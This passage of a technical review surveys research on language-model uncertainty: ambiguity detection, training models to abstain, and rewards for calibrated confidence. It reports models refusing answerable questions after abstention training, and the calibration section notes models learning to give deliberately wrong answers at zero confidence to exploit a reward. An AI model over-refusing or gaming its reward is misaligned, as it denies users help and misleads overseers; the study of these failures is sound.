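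The prompt probably made the problem look worse than it is, because its instruction to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer" discourages requests for clarification. The five main models requested clarification on 0% to 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, but these rates are weak evidence of how they would behave without such an instruction. The prompt might also have made their sampled answers more uniform, because a model that can't mention an ambiguity has to choose an interpretation.

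### Detecting ambiguity separately

If we can't tell from one number where uncertainty comes from, a second might help. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a classifier to estimate whether a question is ambiguous, then combined its output with measures of uncertainty to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. They used six measures and five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B, versions of both that other researchers had trained to vary their answers more, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to handle ambiguous questions.

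Their questions came from three collections. AmbigQA contains questions that people typed into a search engine, with human labels for ambiguity. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, which a Qwen model labelled for this study. NATCONFQA is a small set of yes/no questions. Some of these have conflicting evidence, such as the question of whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues first looked in Llama 3.1 8B for signs that a question was ambiguous. On AmbigQA, each of the six uncertainty measures had an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on activations from a middle layer reached 0.73, and one trained on the final layer reached 0.71. They note that Cole and colleagues tried in 2023 to predict ambiguity from a model's outputs, with results close to chance.

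The activations had an advantage, because a classifier could combine thousands of numbers, while the researchers tested each output measure by itself. Activations did only about as well as outputs on the other collections. On TriviaQA, they reached 0.56 at most, compared with 0.57 for the best output measures. On the questions with conflicting evidence, the middle layer reached 0.60, and counting the different answers in a sample reached 0.59. The evidence that activations contain extra information about ambiguity therefore comes from the one collection with human labels for ambiguous wording.

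Probes could also rely on surface features here, as with the invented city names. Staliūnaitė and colleagues discuss an earlier study that trained probes to distinguish ambiguous questions from clarified versions of the same questions. The clarified versions have systematically different wording, and the signal was strongest in early layers, which mainly process words. AmbigQA's original questions contain fewer such clues, although a probe could still rely on topic if some topics produce more ambiguity than others.

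The researchers trained two small networks to predict errors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. If the classifier gives a question a 70% chance of being ambiguous, the first network's prediction gets a weight of 0.7 and the second's gets 0.3. A simpler version adjusts a single error prediction according to the probability of ambiguity.

The additional information often helped. With Qwen3 14B, weighting the two networks raised the rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. The gains were much smaller when the error predictor already had all six uncertainty measures, from 0.56 to 0.57 on AmbigQA and from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA.

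The improvement probably did not all come from detecting ambiguity. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA, yet its guesses often improved error prediction more than the actual ambiguity labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes/no label, which may be part of the reason. But the classifier probably also passed on other information about which answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, adding the actual labels to a measure based on repeated prompting left its rejection ratio at 0.20, while adding the classifier's guesses raised it to 0.57. It is hard to tell where that information came from, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the classifier used hidden states or only the uncertainty measures.

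Unlike *Why Don't You Know?*, which always treats ambiguity as a reason to ask for clarification, the study counts an answer as correct if it fits any accepted interpretation. Recognising that a question is ambiguous can therefore be a reason to accept an answer. For example, the study accepts two answers to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?": 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The error predictor gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong when it used semantic entropy alone, and almost no chance when it also used the ambiguity classifier.

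Either policy could be a mistake for a truth score. The answer "256 levels" is good enough for someone who wants any correct fact about the game, but someone repairing the machine may need the other number. There is no accepted set of answers about the right to strike, so a classifier that learned to trust varied answers would be especially unhelpful there.

### The knowable and the unknowable

Both studies rely on people or models to label ambiguous questions. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model as a proxy for ground truth and examines single tokens in ordinary text. Only one word fits well after "Vänern is the largest lake in", so a model that is uncertain there is missing a fact. Many words could follow "Vänern is", so no amount of knowledge would remove the uncertainty.

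The researchers selected tokens that a small model was uncertain about, typically with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. If a larger model was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one, they counted it as aleatoric. They then trained probes on the small model's activations to predict which kind of uncertainty it had.

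A linear probe on LLaMA 7B had an AUROC of 0.94 with a 30-billion-parameter reference model and 0.93 with a 65-billion-parameter one. The small model's own entropy reached only 0.54. The researchers had balanced the two groups and matched the preceding token, so the probe couldn't rely on simple clues such as a full stop. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles also worked on other kinds of text, with an AUROC of about 0.8 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites.

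The main figures exclude cases in which the larger model was only moderately more certain. Including them lowered accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter reference from the high 80s to about 75%. A more serious limitation is that the larger model sometimes lacks the relevant knowledge too. If neither model has learned which district the village is in, the method labels the uncertainty as aleatoric, although a map would remove it. This mistake is most likely on questions at the limit of what models and people know, which are the questions elicitation is meant for. The strongest available model also has no larger one to provide its labels.

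Ahdritz and colleagues therefore tried a method that needs no labels and tests whether a model copies a hint. The model first suggests several possible next tokens. For each one, the researchers build a prompt from the original text with that token added, a marker for the start of a new document, and the original text again. They expected a model that was missing a fact to treat the hint as new information and repeat it. If many continuations were possible, the hint should make little difference. The score is the lowest entropy that any hint produces.

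They first tested the idea on a small model trained on artificial questions. Some questions had a fixed answer that the model could memorise, others got a random answer each time, and the first digit of each question showed which kind it was. The trained model copied hints, even wrong ones, on questions with a fixed answer and ignored hints on questions with random answers.

The copying test performed worse on real text. On LLaMA models, its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. On Pythia models, it was only 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy. The results also depended heavily on format. In one test, removing the marker between the two copies lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56.

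The test resembles Johnson and colleagues' pair prediction, but the hint comes from the model itself, so it contains no new information about the world. A model may readily copy the hint because it has learned that documents tend to repeat themselves, regardless of what it knows about lakes.

A later method applies a similar idea to whole answers. It prompts a model with the same question repeatedly, includes earlier answers in the prompt, and measures how strongly the later answers depend on them. It was designed to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which should have made it useful for ambiguous questions. But when Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this repeated-prompting measure with Qwen3 14B, its rejection ratio for predicting errors on AmbigQA was 0.01, the lowest of the six measures and practically the same as random.

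### Why unlabelled methods may miss the signal

Labels made a large difference in the single-token experiments. With LLaMA 7B and a 30-billion-parameter reference, the labelled probe reached 0.94, while the copying test, which used no labels, reached 0.71. The information was in the activations in both cases, but without labels the researchers had to guess how it would affect the model's behaviour, and their guess was only partly right.

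Another problem is that methods based on contrast pairs tend to discard a signal that the question is unsettled, however clearly the model represents it. Whether a model recognises the village's name depends on the question, so a feature for unknown names would be about equally active in the "yes" and "no" versions. PCA subtracts one version from the other, which removes this shared activity, and the loss in contrast-consistent search penalises identical outputs for the two versions.

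An unsupervised method could look at what the two versions have in common instead. It would find many differences between questions, including their subject, length and language. Nothing in the activations indicates which of these differences marks the questions the model can't settle. In Canavan and colleagues' mixture, the method would probably pick out the difference between maths and politics, as contrast-consistent search did.

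A few labels could be enough to find the right direction, and they needn't be answers to hard questions. A program can generate any number of invented names, and a larger model can label tokens for a smaller one. Someone could train a separate probe on such examples and withhold the truth score whenever the probe detects missing knowledge. But the probe might instead learn to recognise strange names if trained on invented cities, or vague wording if trained on questions with a missing detail. Neither kind of example includes an unsettled claim that is clearly worded, such as one about what the law ought to protect.

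## Training experiments: rewarding models for abstaining

Developers can train a model to decline questions itself, instead of attaching a detector that withholds its answers. They need a way to choose which questions it should decline, and early methods based this choice on the model's own mistakes.

### Turning mistakes into labels

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the correct ones. For each question, they then wrote a training text containing the question, the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model was sure, and the reply "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. After fine-tuning on these texts, the model answers a new question and then adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and the latter counts as an abstention.

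Models with 3 to 13 billion parameters that were trained to abstain declined 87% to 99% of the questions in three collections, where the questions contradict common sense or contain made-up concepts. The same models declined 1% to 35% when they were fine-tuned in the ordinary way instead. But a model that declined everything would score 100% on this test. On answerable questions, the 13-billion-parameter model trained to abstain ranked its right answers above its wrong ones much better than an ordinarily fine-tuned model on one data set, but only slightly better on another.

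A variant decided which questions were uncertain without using an answer key. It sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half whose answers varied most as "unsure". The variant did better than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons. But the training texts still contained the correct answers, so the method was not unsupervised in the sense that elicitation requires.

The labels describe the model as it was before training, and training can make them wrong. Suppose a training text names the village's district correctly and then ends with "I am unsure". If the model learns the district from this text, it also learns to express doubt about something it now knows.

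Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, tested how much a model changes when training adds little new knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions that it already answered reliably. Among questions where it had originally given the correct option a probability below 50%, that probability rose on 69%. This figure would include small rises, such as from 10% to 15%, so the share of labels that became wrong was presumably smaller.

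Stale labels can make a model decline to answer too often. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training a model to say "I don't know" reduced its accuracy on trivia questions from 45% to 29%. They also blame opposite labels on similar questions, which arise when the model happens to get one right and the other wrong. To address this, they first do a trial run of fine-tuning, then drop the "I don't know" label from any question on which the model improves.

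Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, avoid fixed labels altogether. They add a special "I don't know" token to the model's vocabulary and continue training it to predict ordinary text. Whenever the model's most likely next token is wrong, they move part of the training target from the correct token to the new one. The share they move is

½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the most likely token).

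Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at 50% and "France" at 20%. The share of the target assigned to "I don't know" is ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.5), or 30%, and "France" gets the other 70%. The "I don't know" share falls to zero once "France" becomes the most likely token, so the target changes as the model's predictions change.

With Mistral 7B, this training raised the share of the model's answers that were correct from 52% to 72.5% on trivia questions, and the model still answered 52% of all the questions correctly. On questions about more obscure subjects, that share rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell to 20.5%. Filtering the original model's answers by semantic entropy did almost as well on the trivia questions and somewhat worse on the obscure ones.

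Training on ordinary text also fails to distinguish missing knowledge from open-ended continuations. After "Vänern is", for example, the model's top prediction often differs from what comes next in the text. The target then shifts towards "I don't know", even if the model has all the relevant information about the lake.

### A reward with three values

Reinforcement learning scores the model's current responses, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions it can't answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use the simple reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question and gives each one an advantage:

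(its reward − the group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of two responses is wrong and the other abstains, their rewards are −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the error has an advantage of −1 and the abstention +1. If the first response is correct instead, the abstention has an advantage of −1. The same reward therefore encourages abstention on inputs the model tends to get wrong and discourages it on inputs the model tends to get right. If errors and abstentions both received −1, the model would learn nothing from the first pair.

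Training Llama 3.1 8B this way reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct ones from 48.8% to 56.6% on questions that came with retrieved documents. Wei and colleagues' "truthfulness" score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, rose from 5.3% to 37.2%. Without the documents, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3% and correct ones from 40.1% to 38.7%, so the score rose only because the model abstained more often. Training with only two reward values produced more correct answers (60.3% with documents) but almost no abstentions.

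Wei and colleagues also tried combining the reward with fixed labels. If the original model had failed a question in all 256 attempts, abstaining on it earned +1 and any other response earned −1, even a correct answer that the model had since learned. This lowered the truthfulness score from 37.2% to 32.7%. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

### Better answers or better abstentions?

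The truthfulness score can rise because a model answers better, chooses better which questions to decline, or declines more of them. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) separates these effects by comparing systems at matched coverage. If a trained model answers 70 out of 100 questions, the study ranks the original model's 100 answers by confidence and withholds the 30 with the lowest confidence. Both systems now answer 70 questions, and the one with the lower selective risk is better.

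They then split selective risk into parts:

selective risk = e/c − answering ability − [(1 − c)/c] × distinguishing ability,

where e is the original model's error rate and c is coverage. Answering ability is the number of mistakes the new system corrects, minus the number of right answers it spoils, divided by the number of questions it answers. Distinguishing ability is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong.

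Suppose the original model gets 40 of the 100 questions wrong. The trained model declines 30 questions, including 24 of those 40, so its distinguishing ability is 24/30, or 80%. On the 70 questions it answers, it corrects 6 of the 16 remaining mistakes but gets 2 questions wrong that the original got right, so it makes 12 mistakes. Its answering ability is 4/70, or 5.7%, and its selective risk is 57.1% − 5.7% − 34.3%, or 17.1%. A filter that withholds 30 of the original answers, 24 of them wrong, has the same distinguishing ability but leaves all 16 mistakes in place, so its selective risk is 22.9%. In this example, the trained model has a lower selective risk only because it gives better answers.

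This is roughly what happened with TruthRL. The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three collections of factual questions. A filter based on the average log-probability of the answer had a distinguishing ability of 59.47%, compared with 74.84% for asking the model whether its answer was true, 84.64% for semantic entropy, and 84.29% for TruthRL. TruthRL's answering ability averaged 5.07%, while a filter's is zero because it doesn't change answers.

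Distinguishing ability depends heavily on how often the original model is wrong. The formula implies that Qwen2.5 7B initially got about 80% of one collection wrong, so withholding its answers at random would also score about 80%. On that collection, log-probability scored 79%, while semantic entropy and TruthRL both scored 92%. The measure may also score TruthRL slightly too high, because it counts an abstention as good if the original model got the question wrong, even when the trained model has since learned to answer it.

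The result suggested a simpler method, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues call TAPS. It trains the model only to answer correctly, then filters its answers. They compared it with R-Tuning, three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and UCPO, a newer method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. The table gives average selective risk at the coverage of each abstention-trained model. Both filters use a probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

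| Abstention training | Its selective risk | Original model, filtered | Accuracy-trained model, filtered (TAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL (average of three versions) | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

TAPS had a lower average risk than R-Tuning, UCPO and TruthRL, by 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points. Filtering the original model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO. The lead over TruthRL is much less secure, with TAPS winning 17 of 27 comparisons. Its advantage came from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model, where its risk was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.30 points higher on average. When the researchers added a probe filter to TruthRL on Qwen3 8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage. Learning to abstain may therefore have some value of its own, but most of TruthRL's apparent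 advantage over a good filter comes from better answers.

Accuracy training can also damage the confidence signals that a filter needs. On Llama 3.1 8B, it often made semantic entropy and the other unsupervised measures worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe remained more reliable because the researchers retrained it on the new model's activations, which requires answers labeled right or wrong.

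### Why changing the reward has so little effect

A user can change a filter's coverage by moving its threshold. With TruthRL, a developer has to change the reward and train the model again, and even that gives little control over coverage. The three versions gave −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining. A model that maximised its expected reward would answer when its chance of being right was above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. But in eight of the nine settings, the three versions' coverage differed by less than five points. In a wider test with Qwen2.5 7B, the model answered nearly everything when abstaining scored −1, the same as an error. Raising the score for abstaining to −0.9 reduced coverage sharply, and raising it further had little effect.

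GRPO's formula probably explains part of this, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward differences. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, the advantages are the same whether abstaining scores −0.9 or 0. The exact reward for abstaining matters only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions.

Subtracting the mean can remove the cost of errors even without this division, as Terven and colleagues point out. Under the threshold rule, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. An answer's reward is therefore a − t, where a is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every response in the group is an answer, the group's mean reward is the mean of a, minus t. Subtracting this from a single answer's reward gives

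(a − t) − (mean of a − t) = a − mean of a.

The threshold t cancels out. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, whether t is 0.5 or 0.95. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero, so the model learns nothing from a question it should decline.

A single abstention in the group restores the penalty for wrong answers. With seven wrong answers, one abstention and t at 0.85, the mean reward is −0.74. Relative to that mean, the abstention gets +0.74 and each wrong answer gets −0.11. But if a model abstains only 1% of the time, just 8% of groups of eight will contain an abstention, so the model has few chances to learn to abstain.

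Terven and colleagues put the threshold in the prompt and trained Qwen3 14B with rewards that depended on it. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on trivia questions by only two points. Coverage fell by about as much in a control where the training reward ignored the stated threshold. They caution that the cancellation may not have caused the weak results.

The penalty for errors also loses its effect when nearly every response is an abstention. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, consider a group of n responses in which one answers and the rest abstain. GRPO gives the answer an advantage of √(n − 1) if it is right and −√(n − 1) if it is wrong. In a group of five, this is +2 or −2, whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right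 exceeds 50%. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, so the model learns to answer questions that it should decline, those where its chance of being right is between 50% and 82%. As it answers them more often, the penalty takes effect again and pushes it back towards abstaining. The answer rate on these questions settles at a level that depends on the number of responses per group, not on the penalty the developer chose.

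Che and colleagues also prove that a model can stop answering questions it knows. They treat abstention as a choice the model makes before it answers. The reward changes this choice with a strength proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.0001 when P is 0.01%. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model should pull P back up, but the same factor multiplies that pull, so both effects weaken as the model approaches total abstention.

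For a model to learn to abstain on every question, answering everything must lose points on average, and easy and hard questions must share a tendency to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, so training weakens the shared tendency to answer, and the model declines the easy questions too. Its average reward still rises from about −1.5 to 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

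Qwen2.5 1.5B collapsed this way in one experiment. On 500 questions from a group the model usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it started answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

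Che and colleagues deliberately chose mixtures of questions that met the conditions for collapse. TruthRL's models did not end up refusing every question. In the October study, they still answered between 19% and 92% of questions, depending on the model and the data. The fading forces explain total collapse better than they explain these narrow ranges, which seem more likely to result from the loss of information about the size of the reward. As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying a threshold only afterwards. Like TAPS, this keeps the decision to abstain out of the training.

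### Saying what is missing

A bare "I don't know" doesn't tell the user whether the model lacks a fact or the question has no answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, April 2026) trains a model to abstain and then identify what is missing. One example question defines a number x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y.

On an unanswerable question, the model receives 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a judge model rates its explanation as matching a reference explanation. On an answerable question, it receives 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". About 30% of the questions in this stage were unanswerable. Before training with these rewards, the researchers fine-tuned the model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 4,600 examples written by the larger DeepSeek-V3. Without this fine-tuning, the model learned to decline 65.1% of unanswerable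 questions but correctly explained the problem in only 8.5%.

With both stages, the share of unanswerable questions that Abstain-R1 declined rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share it both declined and explained correctly rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, reached 52.2% and 46.5% on the same two measures. But Abstain-R1 also declined 20.4% of the answerable questions, compared with 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

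The training raised accuracy on answerable questions from the original model's 48.8% to 57.2%, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it preserves performance on them. However, when they left unanswerable questions out of the training, accuracy reached 67.5% and the model declined only 0.5% of answerable questions. Learning to abstain therefore seems to have reduced the gain in accuracy by about ten points. When they removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions, but also 36.2% of answerable ones.

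The reward also discourages the model from admitting ordinary ignorance. A wrong answer to an answerable question loses no points, while "I don't know" loses one, so a model that had never heard of the village would do best to guess its district. Abstaining is worthwhile only if the question is probably unanswerable. Suppose the model would be right 90% of the time if the question were answerable, and could always explain what was wrong with it if it weren't. It should then abstain only if it is at least 66% sure that the question is unanswerable.

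### Questions without a reference answer

Nearly all these studies use factual questions with a reference answer, so an abstention means "I would probably get this wrong". In Abstain-R1, an abstention comes closer to meaning "this has no settled answer", but Liang and colleagues exclude questions whose meaning is unclear, such as the one about the binoculars. Abstain-R1's reinforcement learning used maths problems. Its earlier fine-tuning included some ethical questions, but the main results combine all subjects.

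If someone entered "yes" as the reference answer to a claim about the right to strike, TruthRL's reward would train the model to say "yes" every time. A semantic entropy filter would then accept that answer, because the sampled answers would all agree.

If a developer instead counted every definite answer to such a claim as an error, training on any group that contained both answers and abstentions would push the model towards abstaining. The developer could give Abstain-R1's larger reward for explaining that the claim depends on values, which would distinguish the claim from a question about a fact the model hasn't learned. Someone would still have to choose the claims and write the reference explanations, including for mixed claims such as the one about the minimum wage.

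## Training experiments: rewarding models for accurate probabilities

Che and colleagues' remedy is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence, which works only if that confidence is accurate. Ordinary training for correct answers tends to make models overconfident, so several groups have tried rewarding accurate confidence directly.

### Why rewarding correctness alone causes overconfidence

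Suppose the answer key says "yes" to 60% of the questions of some kind, and nothing in a question shows which answer it will get. A model that says "yes" with probability x and earns one point for each match has an expected reward of

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

This is highest when x is 1, so a model that started with a well-calibrated 60/40 split would learn to answer "yes" every time, much as it would if trained on its own majority votes.

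Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a similar result, which they call mode collapse, for questions with fixed correct answers. The expected reward is the total probability of all the correct responses, so a model maximises it by giving wrong answers no probability, whether it puts all its probability on one correct response or splits it between several. Their claim that every optimum puts it all on one response is therefore too strong. Such certainty does no harm on questions the model has mastered, but they argue that it carries over to similar questions, where a small change in the wording can change the correct answer while barely affecting the model's probabilities.

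If a model states a numerical confidence along with its answer, a reward based only on correctness ignores that number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward doesn't penalize a confident error any more than an unsure one.

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with rewards only for correctness, its average confidence on problems from a 2024 maths competition rose from about 88% to over 98%. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that training a 7-billion-parameter maths model raised the probabilities of both its right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. A bonus for entropy, which keeps the model's word choices more varied, reduced both effects. In another run, they kept entropy near its original level, and accuracy on competition problems still rose. Much of the overconfidence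 may therefore be an avoidable side effect of training.

### Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q. Its reward is

a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model does better by saying so than by claiming 90%:

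| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 |

Under a correctness-only reward, both reports would earn 0.5 on average.

Suppose the confidence threshold t is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the model counts as answering whenever q is above t. RLCR's reward is then exactly twice the model's average score under the threshold rule. The reward in effect trains the model for every threshold at once, and a user can choose one later. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, that averaging over thresholds in this way gives a model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

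Under RLCR, a model that honestly reports the probability p that its answer is right receives an average reward of p², so it does best to give its most likely answer. Damani and colleagues show that this incentive holds as long as a right answer never receives less reward than a wrong one given with the same confidence. RLCR only just meets this condition, because right and wrong answers both receive zero reward at zero confidence.

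If the penalty were doubled, the expected reward for an honest report would be 2p² − p, which is −0.125 when p is 25%. A model could then get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models can learn to do this on some questions in practical data sets when the reward allows it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed. The table shows results on questions from the same source and average results across six other question sets, which cover trivia, maths, science and common sense.

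| Training | Accuracy, same source | Calibration error, same source | Accuracy, other collections | Calibration error, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After correctness-only training, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100% on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, which implies that the model's confidence was close to 100% on almost every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error, but confidence still differed from accuracy by 21 points on average, which the researchers acknowledge is high.

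The choice of reward affected the error more than analysing uncertainty did. On familiar questions, asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

A version trained on maths gave similar results, with an error of 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.49 after correctness-only training. Fine-tuning the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before this training reduced the error to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

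### Labels that the question does not determine

Damani and colleagues used questions that a better-informed model could answer. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) came closer to testing unsettled questions because it used partly random outcomes. It compared three common training algorithms, which differ in how they turn rewards into advantages. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same question. GRPO subtracts the average reward of all responses to the question, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

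In the first experiment, a program assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories and gave each category its own probability of "yes", from 0 to 1. It then drew each answer at random using its category's probability. The model was a table that chose one of 99 probabilities for each category, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. Because the answers were random, reasoning could not improve on the category's probability of "yes", so the best possible model would report that probability.

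PPO and RLOO learned these rates almost exactly, with calibration errors of 0.005 and 0.002. GRPO gave 99% to categories with a rate above 50% and 1% to those below, for a calibration error of 0.239. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. Accuracy was 75% for all three algorithms, because raising a forecast from 60% to 99% doesn't change which answer it favors.

The second experiment used real data from cells in which biologists had reduced the activity of individual genes. Qwen3-4B predicted whether each reduction would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO, 0.038 with PPO and 0.040 with RLOO. This is a less pure test because some of the uncertainty came from the model's limited knowledge of biology. The comparison also used a late version of the GRPO model, and an earlier one would have looked better because validation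 reward had begun to fall early in training.

### How dividing by the standard deviation distorts the reward

A small example shows why GRPO does this. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 70%, and half the responses in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. The reward is the negative Brier penalty. All the responses face the same outcome, so the group's rewards depend on what it is:

| Outcome | Reward for saying 70% | Reward for saying 90% | Advantage of 90%, mean subtracted | Advantage of 90%, also divided |
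|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (70% of the time) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| "No" (30% of the time) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

After a "yes", the overconfident responses gain a little, and the group's standard deviation is 0.04. After a "no", they lose four times as much, and the standard deviation is 0.16. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small gain count as much as the large loss. Because "yes" is more common, training now favours saying 90%. Once most responses say 90%, the same arithmetic favours 99% over 90%, so the reports keep rising until they reach the limit.

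*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that GRPO pushes forecasts toward when groups are large. This target is each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. In the example, 0.7/0.04 is 17.5 and 0.3/0.16 is about 1.9, so GRPO trains the model as if the true chance of "yes" were 90%. For a group split between 90% and 99%, the figure would be about 98%. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

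The fix is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. Bereket and Leskovec prove that the expected advantages are then proportional to the correct ones. With this change, GRPO's calibration error fell to 0.002 on the artificial questions and 0.036 on the biological ones. RLCR also leaves out the division.

The problem and the fix also appear in large models forecasting real events. Ye and colleagues trained a 106-billion-parameter model to search the news and forecast events from a prediction market. In runs with the division, its probability scores worsened steadily during training, while its accuracy stayed about the same. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B without the division on about 7,000 questions about news events. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the logarithmic score and to 0.057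 with the Brier score. With a rule that gives most weight to errors near 50%, it fell only to 0.095. In theory, all of these rules give the best expected score to honest probabilities, but a model learns to report them in many small steps, and the rules differ in how strongly they reward each step. The main comparison used only one training run per rule.

### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

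Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict. They assume that a model is too confident overall, but more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. One way to lower its average confidence is to produce fewer of its most confident responses, but these are also the most likely to be right. Under these assumptions, they prove that the change that best improves accuracy partly opposes the change that best improves calibration.

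However, the theorem doesn't show that RLCR has to reduce accuracy, because its proof treats accuracy as fixed when deriving how to improve calibration. Suppose half of a model's responses are right and carry 95% confidence, and the other half are wrong and carry 85%. Average confidence is 90% and accuracy is 50%. If the model shifts to 30% right responses and 70% wrong ones, average confidence falls to 88% but accuracy falls to 30%, so the model is more overconfident than before. RLCR would not encourage this shift, because it scores each response against its own outcome. A right response at 95% receives a reward of almost 1, while a wrong one at 85% receives −0.72. The model could also improve its calibration by keeping its answers and stating lower confidence.

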